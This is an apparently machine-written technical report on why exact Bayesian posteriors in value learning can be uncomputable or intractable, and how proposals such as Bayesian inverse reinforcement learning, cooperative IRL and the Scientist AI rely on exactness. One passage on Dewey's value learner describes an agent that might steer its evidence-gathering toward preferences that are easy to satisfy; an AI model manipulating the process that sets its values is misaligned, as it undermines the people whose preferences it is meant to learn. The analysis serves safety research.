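# Computability limits on exact Bayesian value learning, and which guarantees survive approximation

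## What does a Bayesian value learner compute, and what does "uncomputable" mean?

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a machine starts uncertain about what people want and infers it from evidence such as their choices. In the Bayesian version, the machine holds a probability distribution over possible preferences, updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and acts on the result. In this report, "value learner" means any system that holds such uncertainty and updates it.

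Many arguments for value learning assume that the machine has the exact posterior, which is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for a stated prior, a likelihood and some data. An actual system works with an approximate posterior, which may be a batch of samples, a fitted curve or the output of a trained network. In some models the exact posterior would take too long to calculate, and in others no program can produce it, however long the program runs.

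### One choice and two possible preferences

Suppose a travel assistant books trips for a client and considers only two hypotheses about what she cares about. If she cares about comfort, a train journey is worth 2 to her and a flight 0. If she cares about speed, the train is worth 0 and the flight 1. The assistant's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, is 0.3 for comfort and 0.7 for speed.

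To learn from her behaviour the assistant also needs a choice model, the assumed probability that a person with given preferences makes a given choice. The usual one is the softmax, or Boltzmann, model:

P(option) = exp(β × utility of the option) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options

The parameter β measures how reliably a person picks what is better for her. Choice is completely random at β = 0 and approaches perfect optimality as β grows without limit (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the formula to many kinds of behaviour, including demonstrations, spoken instructions and pressing an off switch, by treating each as a choice from a set of options. Economists call the same model the multinomial logit. For pairs of options it is the Bradley–Terry model, which is used in much of the training of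 language models on human preferences.

Now the client takes the train once. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one:

P(preference | choice) = P(choice | preference) × P(preference) / P(choice)

With β = 1 the numbers are these.

| | Comfort | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.300 | 0.700 |
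| Probability of taking the train | e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.881 | 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269 |
| Prior × probability | 0.264 | 0.188 |
| Posterior (after dividing by 0.452) | 0.584 | 0.416 |

The assistant then picks the action with the highest posterior expected utility. Booking a train has expected utility 0.584 × 2 = 1.168, and booking a flight has 0.416 × 1 = 0.416, so it books the train. Using the prior alone, it would have booked the flight, which had expected utility 0.7 compared with 0.6 for the train. The assistant prefers the train when the probability of comfort is above 1/3.

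"Exact" here describes only the arithmetic, so an exact result can still rest on wrong inputs. For example, the same train journey raises comfort to 0.779 when β = 2 but leaves it at 0.3 when β = 0. Standard methods treat β as one fixed level of noise for all feedback, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) challenges this by letting β vary with context.

The formula itself can also be questioned. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives softmax from axioms. The main one is that the relative odds of two options must not depend on which other options are available. The derivation needs at least three options; with only two, as in the travel example, other increasing functions of the utility difference also satisfy this axiom. Pitis also warns that the axiom fails for options that resemble one another. If the timetable listed two identical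 trains, softmax would raise the probability of a client who cares about speed taking a train from 0.269 to 0.424, even though the choice is essentially the same.

### Computing a number to any accuracy

The figure 0.584 is rounded. The exact value has a decimal expansion that never ends, so no program can finish writing it down. Mathematicians therefore use a weaker requirement. A real number is computable if some program, given any whole number n, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with π. Once a correct algorithm has printed 3.1415, the true value must lie between 3.1415 and 3.1416, and printing more digits makes that interval as small as we like. The error bound is essential, so a program that produces good guesses without showing how close they are does not meet the definition.

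Under Turing's original 1936 definition, a number was computable if a program could print its digits one by one. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, show why this definition causes problems. Suppose a program must add two numbers whose digits arrive one at a time, and they begin 0.222… and 0.777…. The sum so far is 0.999…, but a later pair of digits could either produce a carry that brings it to 1.000… or leave it below 1. The program can't print even the first digit until it knows which, and it may have to wait forever. The modern definition avoids this problem because 1 is an acceptable approximation in either case.

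A real number can have an endless expansion, so a program that computes a function of real numbers can't read its whole input. Instead, it requests the input at whatever precision it needs, and it must return the output at whatever precision the user asked for. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* (Braverman, 2018) gives squaring as an example. To find x² to within 2⁻ⁿ for an x between 0 and 1, the program requests x to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ and squares that approximation. Squaring at most doubles the error, so the answer is within 2⁻ⁿ of x².

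Every computable function is continuous, as Émile Borel stated as early as 1912, according to *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016). A program that returns an answer has run for finitely many steps, so it has read its input to only finite precision. Any other input that agrees to that precision can lead to the same answer, so nearby inputs must have nearby outputs. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some point is therefore not computable, because at the jump no finite precision is enough to determine which side the input is on.

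The travel assistant's posterior is computable because it comes from exponentials, products, a sum and division by a nonzero number, all of which are computable. Its choice of action, however, jumps from flight to train as the probability of comfort passes 1/3. If that probability were exactly 1/3, a program that kept computing it more precisely until it could identify the strictly better option would never finish.

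The program can avoid this problem by accepting a small loss. It computes both expected utilities to within ε/2 and chooses the action with the larger estimate. This action is epsilon-optimal, meaning that its expected utility is at most ε below that of the best action. Near a tie, the program may choose either action, depending on the approximations it received, but the two are worth almost the same to the client.

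A continuous function can be uncomputable. For example, a constant function is continuous, but no program can compute it if its value is an uncomputable number. Such numbers can be constructed from the halting problem.

### The halting problem

A program either stops after finitely many steps or runs for ever. For example, a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes will stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop on that input. Running the program answers this only if it stops, because a program that is still running might stop later.

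No program can solve this problem for every case. If some program H could, a programmer could use it to write a program q that takes the text of any program p and runs H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. The program q then loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When q is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it won't. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

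Stephen Kleene gave this self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Textbooks usually credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu find neither the problem nor this argument there, though Turing did prove closely related problems undecidable.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. For any one program, the right answer is either "yes" or "no", and a trivial program prints it. Likewise, any single posterior probability, rounded to three decimals, is the output of some program. A posterior is uncomputable if no single program can compute it to every accuracy for every observation it is supposed to cover.

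### Approaching a number without knowing how close

Some probabilities are exactly defined but uncomputable. For example, suppose we number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, then toss a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss i, we run program i on its own text. The probability h that the chosen program eventually stops is the sum of 2⁻ⁱ over every i whose program stops.

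A computer can approximate h from below by running all the programs in turns, a few steps at a time, and adding 2⁻ⁱ whenever program i stops. If programs 1 and 3 have stopped, the total is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, and h may be anywhere from there up to 1. The total converges to h, but a program that could compute h to any accuracy would solve the halting problem. To find out whether program n stops, we could wait until the total was less than 2⁻ⁿ below h. If program n was still running then, it would never stop, because stopping would add 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above h.

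These numbers are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach them from below but can't give a bound on the remaining error. Turing already knew that a computable, increasing and bounded sequence need not have a computable limit, as *Computability and analysis* (2012) recounts. If a program can also approach the number from above, the number is computable, because the gap between the two sequences bounds the error.

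The posterior is harder to compute because Bayes' rule involves division. If a program can approximate the numerator and denominator only from below, their quotient can rise or fall as the approximations improve. For example, if the approximations go from 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.12 and 0.40, and then to 0.30 and 0.40, the estimated posterior falls from 0.50 to 0.30 and then rises to 0.75. The estimates still converge if the true denominator is not zero, so the posterior is limit computable. This means that successive estimates approach the right value, but nothing indicates when they are close.

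Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare a limit-computable calculation to an anytime algorithm. A user can stop it at any time and take the current answer, which will be close to the true value if it has run long enough, but she can't know how long is enough. They also point out that an ordinary computer can't even approximate anything that isn't limit computable. Conditional probabilities from the simplest kind of universal mixture, an average over every hypothesis that programs can generate or approach from below, are limit computable.

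### Uncomputable, intractable, undetermined

The objection that a machine "cannot do exact Bayesian inference" can refer to quite different obstacles, with different remedies.

If a posterior is uncomputable, no program can compute it, however much time and memory it has. This problem is most familiar from AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a universal mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) repeats the objection that neither AIXI nor its associated measure of intelligence is computable. The problem also arises without such an enormous set of hypotheses. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs models in which every ingredient is computable but the posterior is not. A designer faced with an uncomputable posterior has to change the model or accept a weaker sense of "compute". Lopez-Wild also concludes that if no computable agent can satisfy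 a rule of rational belief, that rule cannot be a norm for real agents.

A problem is intractable if a program could solve it, but not in any usable time. Ackerman and colleagues observe that a program can always compute the posterior when the hypotheses and possible observations are finite in number and their probabilities are computable. The problem may still be intractable. Suppose that 300 yes-or-no questions describe a person's preferences. The answers can be combined in 2³⁰⁰ ways, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to add up one by one. Sometimes the model has enough structure to avoid the sum. If the 300 answers are independent and each observation concerns only one of them, 300 small updates are enough.

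For other models, there is good reason to expect no shortcut. Cryptographers rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, they believe, infeasible to reverse. Sampling from the posterior over such a function's random input, given its output, would reverse it. Jeon and colleagues describe the Bayesian update over rewards as "often intractable", and researchers therefore approximate it or keep only the single best-fitting reward function.

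The remaining obstacle is that a person's choices may not contain the information the learner needs. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that crosses a small grid with a rug on it, where the unknowns are how much a person cares about keeping off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. The person is shown one route over the rug and one around it, and picks the one around. Both routes end at the goal, so her choice carries no information about how much the goal matters to her. If the prior treats the three weights as independent, the exact posterior for the goal's weight is the same as its prior, and more computation would not improve on it.

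The robot needs a different question. The travel assistant has a milder version of the same problem, since its posterior is computable with few resources but still assigns probability 0.416 to the preference it did not act on. More journeys would help the assistant, but no number of observed choices can resolve some ambiguities. For example, doubling every utility and halving β leaves every softmax probability unchanged, so choices cannot distinguish the two descriptions.

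### Measuring the error of an approximation

When the exact posterior is uncomputable or intractable, a system has to use an approximate one, and the size of the error matters. For example, the travel assistant's approximation might assign a probability of 0.9 to comfort and 0.1 to speed, when the exact values are 0.584 and 0.416.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Here it is 0.9 − 0.584 = 0.316. The distance always equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome, so with more than two outcomes you don't need to check every event. *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies* (2026) gives a short proof. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no possible outcome in common.

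KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities, with the expectation taken under the first of them. From exact to approximate, using natural logarithms, it is

0.584 × ln(0.584/0.9) + 0.416 × ln(0.416/0.1) ≈ 0.34

In the other order it is about 0.25. The order matters most when an approximation drops a hypothesis. If the assistant put probability 1 on comfort and 0 on speed, the total variation distance would be 0.416 and the divergence from approximate to exact would be about 0.54, but the divergence from exact to approximate would be infinite. The infinite value reflects a real defect, because Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplying them, so a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero however strongly later evidence supports it.

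Pinsker's inequality, as stated in *Deep-water and shallow-water limits of statistical equilibria* (2024), says that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For the travel assistant, this bound is about 0.41 with the two distributions in one order and 0.35 in the other, both above the true distance of 0.316. Total variation distance gives no such upper bound on KL divergence. An approximation that gives probability 0 to a hypothesis whose exact probability is 0.001 has a total variation distance of only 0.001 but an infinite divergence from the exact posterior. KL divergence also adds across independent observations, which makes it convenient for long sequences of predictions.

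## Which value-learning proposals assume exact inference, and at which step?

The harm caused by an error in the posterior depends on how the system uses the posterior. The travel assistant uses it once, to choose a booking. Some other designs need a posterior for every possible future, some need only the posterior's mean, and some use the exact posterior as a target for training a neural network.

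### A pool of utility functions

In 2011 Daniel Dewey introduced the term "value learner" for an agent with a pool of possible utility functions. Each function U in the pool assigns a number to a complete history h, meaning everything the agent does and observes up to some final step. The agent gives each available action a score and takes the action with the highest:

score(action) = Σₕ P₁(h | past, action) × Σ_U U(h) × P₂(U | h)

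P₁ predicts how the history will continue. P₂ assigns each utility function a probability given the complete history, so the designer has to specify what counts as evidence about which one is right.

P₂ appears inside the sum over futures, so the agent needs a posterior for every history that might occur. Suppose the travel assistant can either book now or first watch the client choose one trip for herself. If it books now, its best choice is the flight, with expected utility 0.7. If it watches, it will see her take a train with probability 0.452 and a flight with probability 0.548. Its probability for comfort will be 0.584 after seeing the train and 0.065 after seeing the flight. It would book a train in the first case and a flight in the second, for an expected utility of 0.452 × 1.168 + 0.548 × 0.935 ≈ 1.04. The assistant can discover that watching adds 0.34 to expected utility only by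 computing both posteriors in advance.

Dewey's formula is a definition that applies to whatever P₁ and P₂ the designer supplies, and it sets no limit on computation. But the two distributions must be consistent with each other. In the example, the two possible posteriors average out to the prior, because 0.452 × 0.584 + 0.548 × 0.065 ≈ 0.3, so the assistant can't expect watching to shift its belief in either direction. Suppose an approximation gives comfort a probability of 0.9 after a train journey and is otherwise exact. The average rises to 0.44, and watching appears to be worth 1.33 instead of 1.04. An assistant with this flaw would give up too much utility to watch. If it could also choose which evidence to collect, it might favour evidence that shifts its belief towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

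*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this kind of manipulation, in which an agent interferes with the process that sets its values. It reports a full solution for agents that hold probability distributions over utility functions. The client in the travel example is protected by coherence, meaning that both distributions come from a single model in which the assistant's actions don't change her preferences. An approximation that treats each history separately can destroy this protection, although a wrong prior does not.

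### Inferring a reward function from an expert

Dewey's definition does not specify what the evidence is. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's actions. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. It has N states, a set of actions, known probabilities of moving between states, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The unknown is the reward function R, which assigns a number to each state.

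The learner sees the expert take action a₁ in state s₁, a₂ in s₂ and so on. Let Q*(s, a, R) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Putting Q* in place of utility in the softmax model leads to their posterior:

P(R | observations) = (1/Z′) × exp(α × Σᵢ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) × P(R)

Here α does the job of β, and Z′ scales the total probability to one. Ramachandran and Amir describe Z′ as hard to compute.

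Their formula also does not show that softmax divides by a sum over the available actions. This sum depends on R, so a single constant cannot replace it. Leaving it out would raise the travel assistant's probability for comfort from 0.584 to 0.76. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum in its likelihood.

The most useful theorem in the 2007 paper is that the best policy under the posterior is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. For any fixed policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action in each state, the expected total reward is linear in the reward function R, so averaging that total over the posterior gives the same result as evaluating the policy once with the mean reward function.

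The theorem holds for any distribution over rewards, exact or approximate, and two very different posteriors with the same mean lead to the same policy. It assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities, receives no further evidence and can find the optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir state it for every p-norm of the losses across states, but their proof supports only p = 1, where the losses add up. For larger p, a policy can sometimes do better by concentrating its losses under the same few reward functions.

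"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" estimates the posterior mean with a random walk called PolicyWalk. At each step, the walk proposes a neighbouring reward function and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two posterior densities. The normalising constant Z′ cancels in this ratio, so it never has to be computed. The paper proves that, with a uniform prior and N states, the walk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps, provided that the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

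They say this condition isn't restrictive, because multiplying every reward by the same constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the choice model, however, shrinking the rewards makes the expert's choices more erratic unless α grows to compensate. If α grows in proportion to N, the bound in their proof becomes exponential in N. Even when the condition holds, the constant can be huge: with α = 1, γ = 0.9 and a largest reward of 1/N, the bound contains a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. An upper bound of this size doesn't show that the walk is slow. In their experiments on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies better than an earlier non-Bayesian algorithm.

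According to Bajgar and colleagues, the posterior can be calculated analytically only in a few special cases, and sampling scales poorly to problems with many dimensions. They instead fit a Gaussian distribution to the Q* values and derive the rewards from it. Their method is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels, in two Atari games. This approximation introduces errors that longer training cannot remove. For example, the method treats the maximum of several Gaussian quantities as Gaussian, which it is not.

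### A game in which only the human knows the reward

An expert who acts as if no robot were watching may be a poor teacher. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore make the human a player in a shared game. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions. Only the human knows the parameter θ, which describes what she wants. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it after each of her actions:

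new belief(θ) ∝ old belief(θ) × P(her action | θ, her policy)

Her own policy serves as the choice model. A solution is a pair of policies that together maximise the expected discounted reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding this pair reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with one decision-maker and a partly hidden state. The decision-maker is a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that lists one action for each possible θ. The human, who knows θ, takes the action listed for it, and the coordinator then rules out every θ for which the rule lists a different action. The hidden state is the pair (world state, θ), so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ, or |S| × |Θ|.

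Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This result requires the belief to be the exact posterior under the policy that the human actually follows, and the two policies to be exactly optimal together. The players must also have agreed on the policies before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality".

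The reduction makes the problem exponentially easier than general problems with two decision-makers and private information, but they warn that it may still be very challenging. One reason is the number of rules the coordinator can issue, which is already 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with two human actions and ten values of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor without losing optimality by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also allows for a human who is not perfectly rational. Planning with a hidden state remains hard in general.

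In a small example from the 2016 paper, a robot can choose the best action without knowing its full posterior. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose she makes two staples exactly when θ is below 1/3. When the robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with mean 1/6. The robot has nothing more to learn and the reward is linear in θ, so only the mean matters. It makes 90 staples, worth 75 in expectation, and would do the same for any belief with a mean below 4/9.

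Now let θ be 0.49. If the human ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 to 0.554.

A robot that assumes she ignores it expects her to make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. The uniform prior gives that value probability zero, so when she does make one of each, Bayes' rule gives 0/0 and does not define a posterior. If the robot settles on θ = 0.5 anyway, its belief is almost always false, but making 50 of each is still the right decision throughout that range of θ.

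Researchers can avoid the need for a jointly optimal pair by fixing a model of the human and optimising only the robot. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues did this in *AssistanceZero* (2025) for an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, where the house is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures. The system uses a neural network to predict rewards and the human's actions, instead of updating a probability for each structure, and a search algorithm plans with these predictions. With a simulated human, the assistant raised the average share of the house completed from 70.8% to 79.8% and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions. These results measure how helpful the assistant is, but not how close its predictions are to the exact posterior.

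Theoretical guarantees are weaker when the world itself is partly hidden. *General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, a short technical note, gives conditions under which the players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain more than ε by changing policy alone. The note describes these conditions as "arguably very strong". Even when they hold, the players may reach an equilibrium that is worse for both than another one.

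### An exact posterior as a training target

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, plan for approximation from the start. They propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. Its hypotheses are theories T that explain the data D by cause and effect, and longer theories have exponentially lower prior probability. To answer a question X, it should average the answers Y that the theories predict:

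P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

The uncertainty covers human intentions as well as facts. If an instruction has several plausible readings, the system averages the predicted harm over them instead of committing to one.

Bengio and colleagues call the exact posterior intractable to compute and would train a neural network to approximate it. The training loss reaches its minimum only when the network's output equals the exact posterior. They expect a real network to fall short of that minimum, so their convergence guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited computing power. If the theories can include arbitrary programs, the exact posterior is also uncomputable.

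They distinguish two ways training can fall short. A network may describe a good theory slightly wrongly, so they suggest putting confidence intervals around its probabilities and rejecting risky actions at a more cautious threshold. It may also miss a good theory altogether. They would reduce this risk by giving it every existing scientific theory to evaluate, but they acknowledge that nothing guarantees it will find the rest. Missing a theory is more troubling for safety, because that theory may be the only one that predicts a particular harm.

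The safety argument in a later version of the proposal does not require the predictor to perform exact inference. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, even if the predictor has not reached the minimum loss. However, the paper's definition of danger still depends on the exact posterior, which it uses instead of the true distribution to measure the probability of harm.

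### Where exactness enters

The last column lists what each proposal's definition or main theorem assumes is exact. Deference proposals, such as the off-switch game and mentor-guided agents, add a step in which the machine decides whether to leave the choice to a human.

| Proposal | Hypothesis space | Type of data | Quantity that must be exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey's value learner | Pool of utility functions over complete histories | The agent's actions and observations, with a rule for what counts as evidence | Expected utility under P₁ and P₂, with a posterior for every possible history |
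| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Reward functions on the states of a known decision process | An expert's actions in observed states | Mean reward under the posterior, and the optimal policy for that mean |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Reward parameters θ | Actions of a human who knows θ and takes the robot into account | The robot's posterior over θ at each step, and the jointly optimal pair of policies |
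| Cooperative game with a fixed human model | Reward parameters θ, such as target houses | Actions of a human who follows the assumed model | The posterior under that model, and the robot's best response to it |
| Scientist AI | Theories in natural or formal language | Observations, including records of what people have said | The posterior that defines the minimum of the training loss; the deployed network only approximates it |

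## Can a posterior be uncomputable when the model itself is a program?

Every proposal in the table starts from a prior and a model of the evidence. Suppose a designer writes the prior and the choice model as a single program, which draws a hidden preference at random and then simulates the behaviour of a person who has it. Each run gives her a perfect sample, and she can run the program as often as she likes. Probabilistic programming languages exist for writing such models, and their users would like a general routine that computes the posterior from any such model and an observation.

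Ackerman and colleagues proved that no such routine exists. They also constructed individual models whose posterior no program can compute, even one written for that model alone.

If an observation has positive probability, exact sampling from the posterior is possible in principle. A routine runs the model repeatedly until its behaviour matches the observation, and the hidden preference in that run is an exact sample from the posterior. Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012) call this procedure QUERY in *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation*. It can be very slow. In *Daniel Roy on probabilistic programming and AI*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Roy notes that its running time is inversely proportional to the probability of the data.

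The problem starts with measurements on a continuous scale, such as a response time or the position of a slider. A typical model gives every exact value probability zero, so QUERY would reject every run and Bayes' rule would give 0/0.

### Posteriors for observations of probability zero

In 1933 Andrey Kolmogorov avoided the 0/0 by defining the conditional probabilities for all possible observations together. Let f(x) be the probability that a client prefers comfort, given the measurement x. Kolmogorov required that integrating f over any range of measurements, weighted by how likely they are, gives the probability that she prefers comfort and the measurement falls in that range. Changing f at a single point alters none of these integrals, so the requirement does not determine f's value at any single point.

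Any two continuous versions of f agree at every x where the data can fall, so requiring continuity gives "the posterior given exactly x" a single meaning.

Existing software still handles such observations badly. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) gives an example in which a program draws X from a normal distribution centred on 0, and the user observes that X² is exactly 4. By symmetry, X is 2 or −2 with probability 1/2 each. The usual recipe, which replaces probabilities with densities, has a denominator of zero here. A common patch assigns each value a "probability" of 2, for a total of 4. Some systems draw samples from the prior, give all of them weight zero and report no error.

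In Saad's example, the right answer is easy to compute once it is properly defined. Ackerman and colleagues study models where the right answer is already clear but computing it is the problem.

### A random rational or a random real

Their simplest model tosses a fair coin. On heads, it picks a rational number between 0 and 1 from a fixed list r₀, r₁, r₂, …, choosing r₀ with probability 1/2, r₁ with probability 1/4, and so on. On tails, it picks a real number uniformly between 0 and 1. The user sees the number and has to infer how the coin landed.

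A uniform draw is irrational with probability one, so the exact posterior for heads is 1 if the number is rational and 0 if it is irrational. A program that reads the number digit by digit can never determine which it is. The digits 0.3333333333 fit 1/3, but they also fit infinitely many other rationals and infinitely many irrationals. A computable function must be continuous, and the posterior jumps between 0 and 1 in every interval, however short, so it is uncomputable. Excluding any set of observations with total probability zero does not remove the jumps.

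Ackerman and colleagues trace an older negative result to the same cause. In 1988 Osherson, Stob and Weinstein described a type of computable Bayesian learner that fails to identify a set from random examples, although other computable methods succeed. Roy later found that the posterior in their construction is also discontinuous everywhere.

The coin model's posterior is uncomputable at each exact point, but it is computable on average if occasional mistakes are acceptable. A program can use the first nine rationals on the list, answering "heads" if the observed number lies within a certain tiny distance of one of them and "tails" otherwise. Its average error is below 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002, and using more rationals makes the error arbitrarily small.

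### A general routine, and how to defeat it

Even if we exclude models with discontinuous posteriors, no single routine can compute the posterior for all the others, because a very slight change in the model can completely change the posterior at one point.

Suppose a routine has approximated a model to within 0.01. In the metric used here, two distributions are close if one can be turned into the other by moving a little probability any distance and the rest a short distance. Fix an observation x. We can construct a second model by shifting 99.5% of the first model's probability slightly, so that none of it is exactly at x, and placing the other 0.5% exactly at x, paired with a preference for comfort. This second model is still within 0.01 of the routine's approximation, but its posterior at x gives comfort a probability of 1. If the 0.5% were paired with a preference for speed instead,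 that probability would be 0.

A finite approximation of the joint distribution therefore determines nothing about the posterior at a single point, for any model or any x. Ackerman and colleagues note that the argument would also work with sharp but continuous bumps instead of probability on single points.

A routine might do better by reading the model's source code instead of approximating its probabilities, and the next theorem addresses this possibility. Let K be any routine that reads a model's code and an observation x and outputs claims about the posterior, such as "comfort has probability above 0.6". K may output nothing, but any claim it outputs must be true. Given K, a model and x, a mechanical procedure produces new code for the same model on which K never outputs anything informative.

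The new code describes its model by listing facts about the joint distribution one after another. Kleene's recursion theorem lets the code use its own text, so while it copies the facts of the original model, it also runs K on that text and x. If K ever outputs an informative fact, the code stops copying and switches to a different model that fits every fact listed so far but has a posterior at x that contradicts K's output. The 0.5% trick guarantees that such a model is available.

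K would then have output a falsehood, which it never does. K therefore outputs nothing informative on this code, so the code never switches and keeps describing the original model. K might still succeed on the original code. The theorem rules out a routine that succeeds on every way of writing a model down, but an expert might still be able to work out each model's posterior separately.

### Halting times in the digits of a number

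The central theorem rules out that possibility with one fixed model. It uses a numbered list of all programs, starting from program 0.

1. Pick a program number N. Program 0 has probability 0.8, program 1 has 0.16, and each later program has a fifth of the probability of the one before.
2. Write a number X between 0 and 1 in binary, one digit at a time, while running program N one step per digit. As long as the program is running, choose each digit with a fair coin.
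3. If the program stops, choose the digit for that step with a biased coin that gives 0 with probability 2/3.
4. Choose all later digits with a fair coin.

The user observes X and has to infer N. The model itself is easy to run, because writing the fiftieth digit takes at most fifty steps of program N. *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) includes a short code version of the model.

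If program n never stops, all digits are fair and X is uniform, with density 1 everywhere. If it stops at some step, the density is 4/3 for numbers whose digit at that step is 0, and 2/3 for numbers whose digit there is 1. By Bayes' rule,

P(N = n | X = x) = P(N = n) × density(x | n) / Σₘ P(N = m) × density(x | m)

To see what the denominator contains, multiply each density by 3 and call the result aₘ. It is 3 if program m never stops, 4 if it stops and x has a 0 at that step, and 2 if it stops and x has a 1 there. The denominator is then proportional to

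S = a₀ + a₁/5 + a₂/25 + a₃/125 + …

Written in base 5, S has one digit for each program, and each digit is 2, 3 or 4. The posterior for program 0 is a₀/S. Anyone who knows a₀ and can compute this posterior to any accuracy can compute S, read off its digits, and find out which programs stop.

For example, suppose program 0 stops and x has a 0 at that step, so a₀ = 4. The posterior for program 0 then depends mainly on what program 1 does.

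| Program 1 | a₁ | P(N = 0 given x) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops, and x has a 0 at that step | 4 | 0.800 to 0.816 |
| Never stops | 3 | 0.833 to 0.851 |
| Stops, and x has a 1 at that step | 2 | 0.870 to 0.889 |

The ranges do not overlap, whatever the later programs do, so knowing the posterior to within 0.005 would settle whether program 1 halts. Each later program requires about five times the accuracy of the one before it. A program that could compute the posterior to any desired accuracy would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

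Unlike the coin model's posterior, this model's posterior remains uncomputable even if occasional errors are allowed. Ackerman and colleagues show that no program can compute it on any set of observations with total probability above 5/6, or compute it on average. *Conditional measure and the violation of Van Lambalgen's theorem for Martin-Löf randomness* (Bauwens, 2015) gives a simpler model with a continuous posterior. For almost every exact observation in that model, no program can compute the posterior, even if it can read any number of the observation's digits.

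For any single fixed accuracy, some program can compute the posterior. A table recording whether and when each of the first four programs stops is enough to get the posterior for program 0 to within 0.001, because all the later programs together shift the result by less than that. Higher accuracy takes a longer table, and no single program can fill in the tables of every length.

The posterior is still limit computable. An algorithm can treat every program still running as if it will never stop, calculate the posterior on that basis, and revise it whenever one stops. The answers converge to the right value except on a set of observations with probability zero, but there is no general way to tell when they are close. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2015), in *On computability and disintegration*, show that this is typical. For models with a unique continuous posterior, conditioning is exactly as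 hard as finding the limit of an arbitrary convergent sequence, meaning that a device that could do either could be used to do the other.

### Smoothing the posterior

In the digit model, the posterior jumps at fractions such as 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4, where binary digits change. These points have total probability zero, but the jumps might still seem to be what makes the posterior uncomputable, so Ackerman and colleagues built a second version without them.

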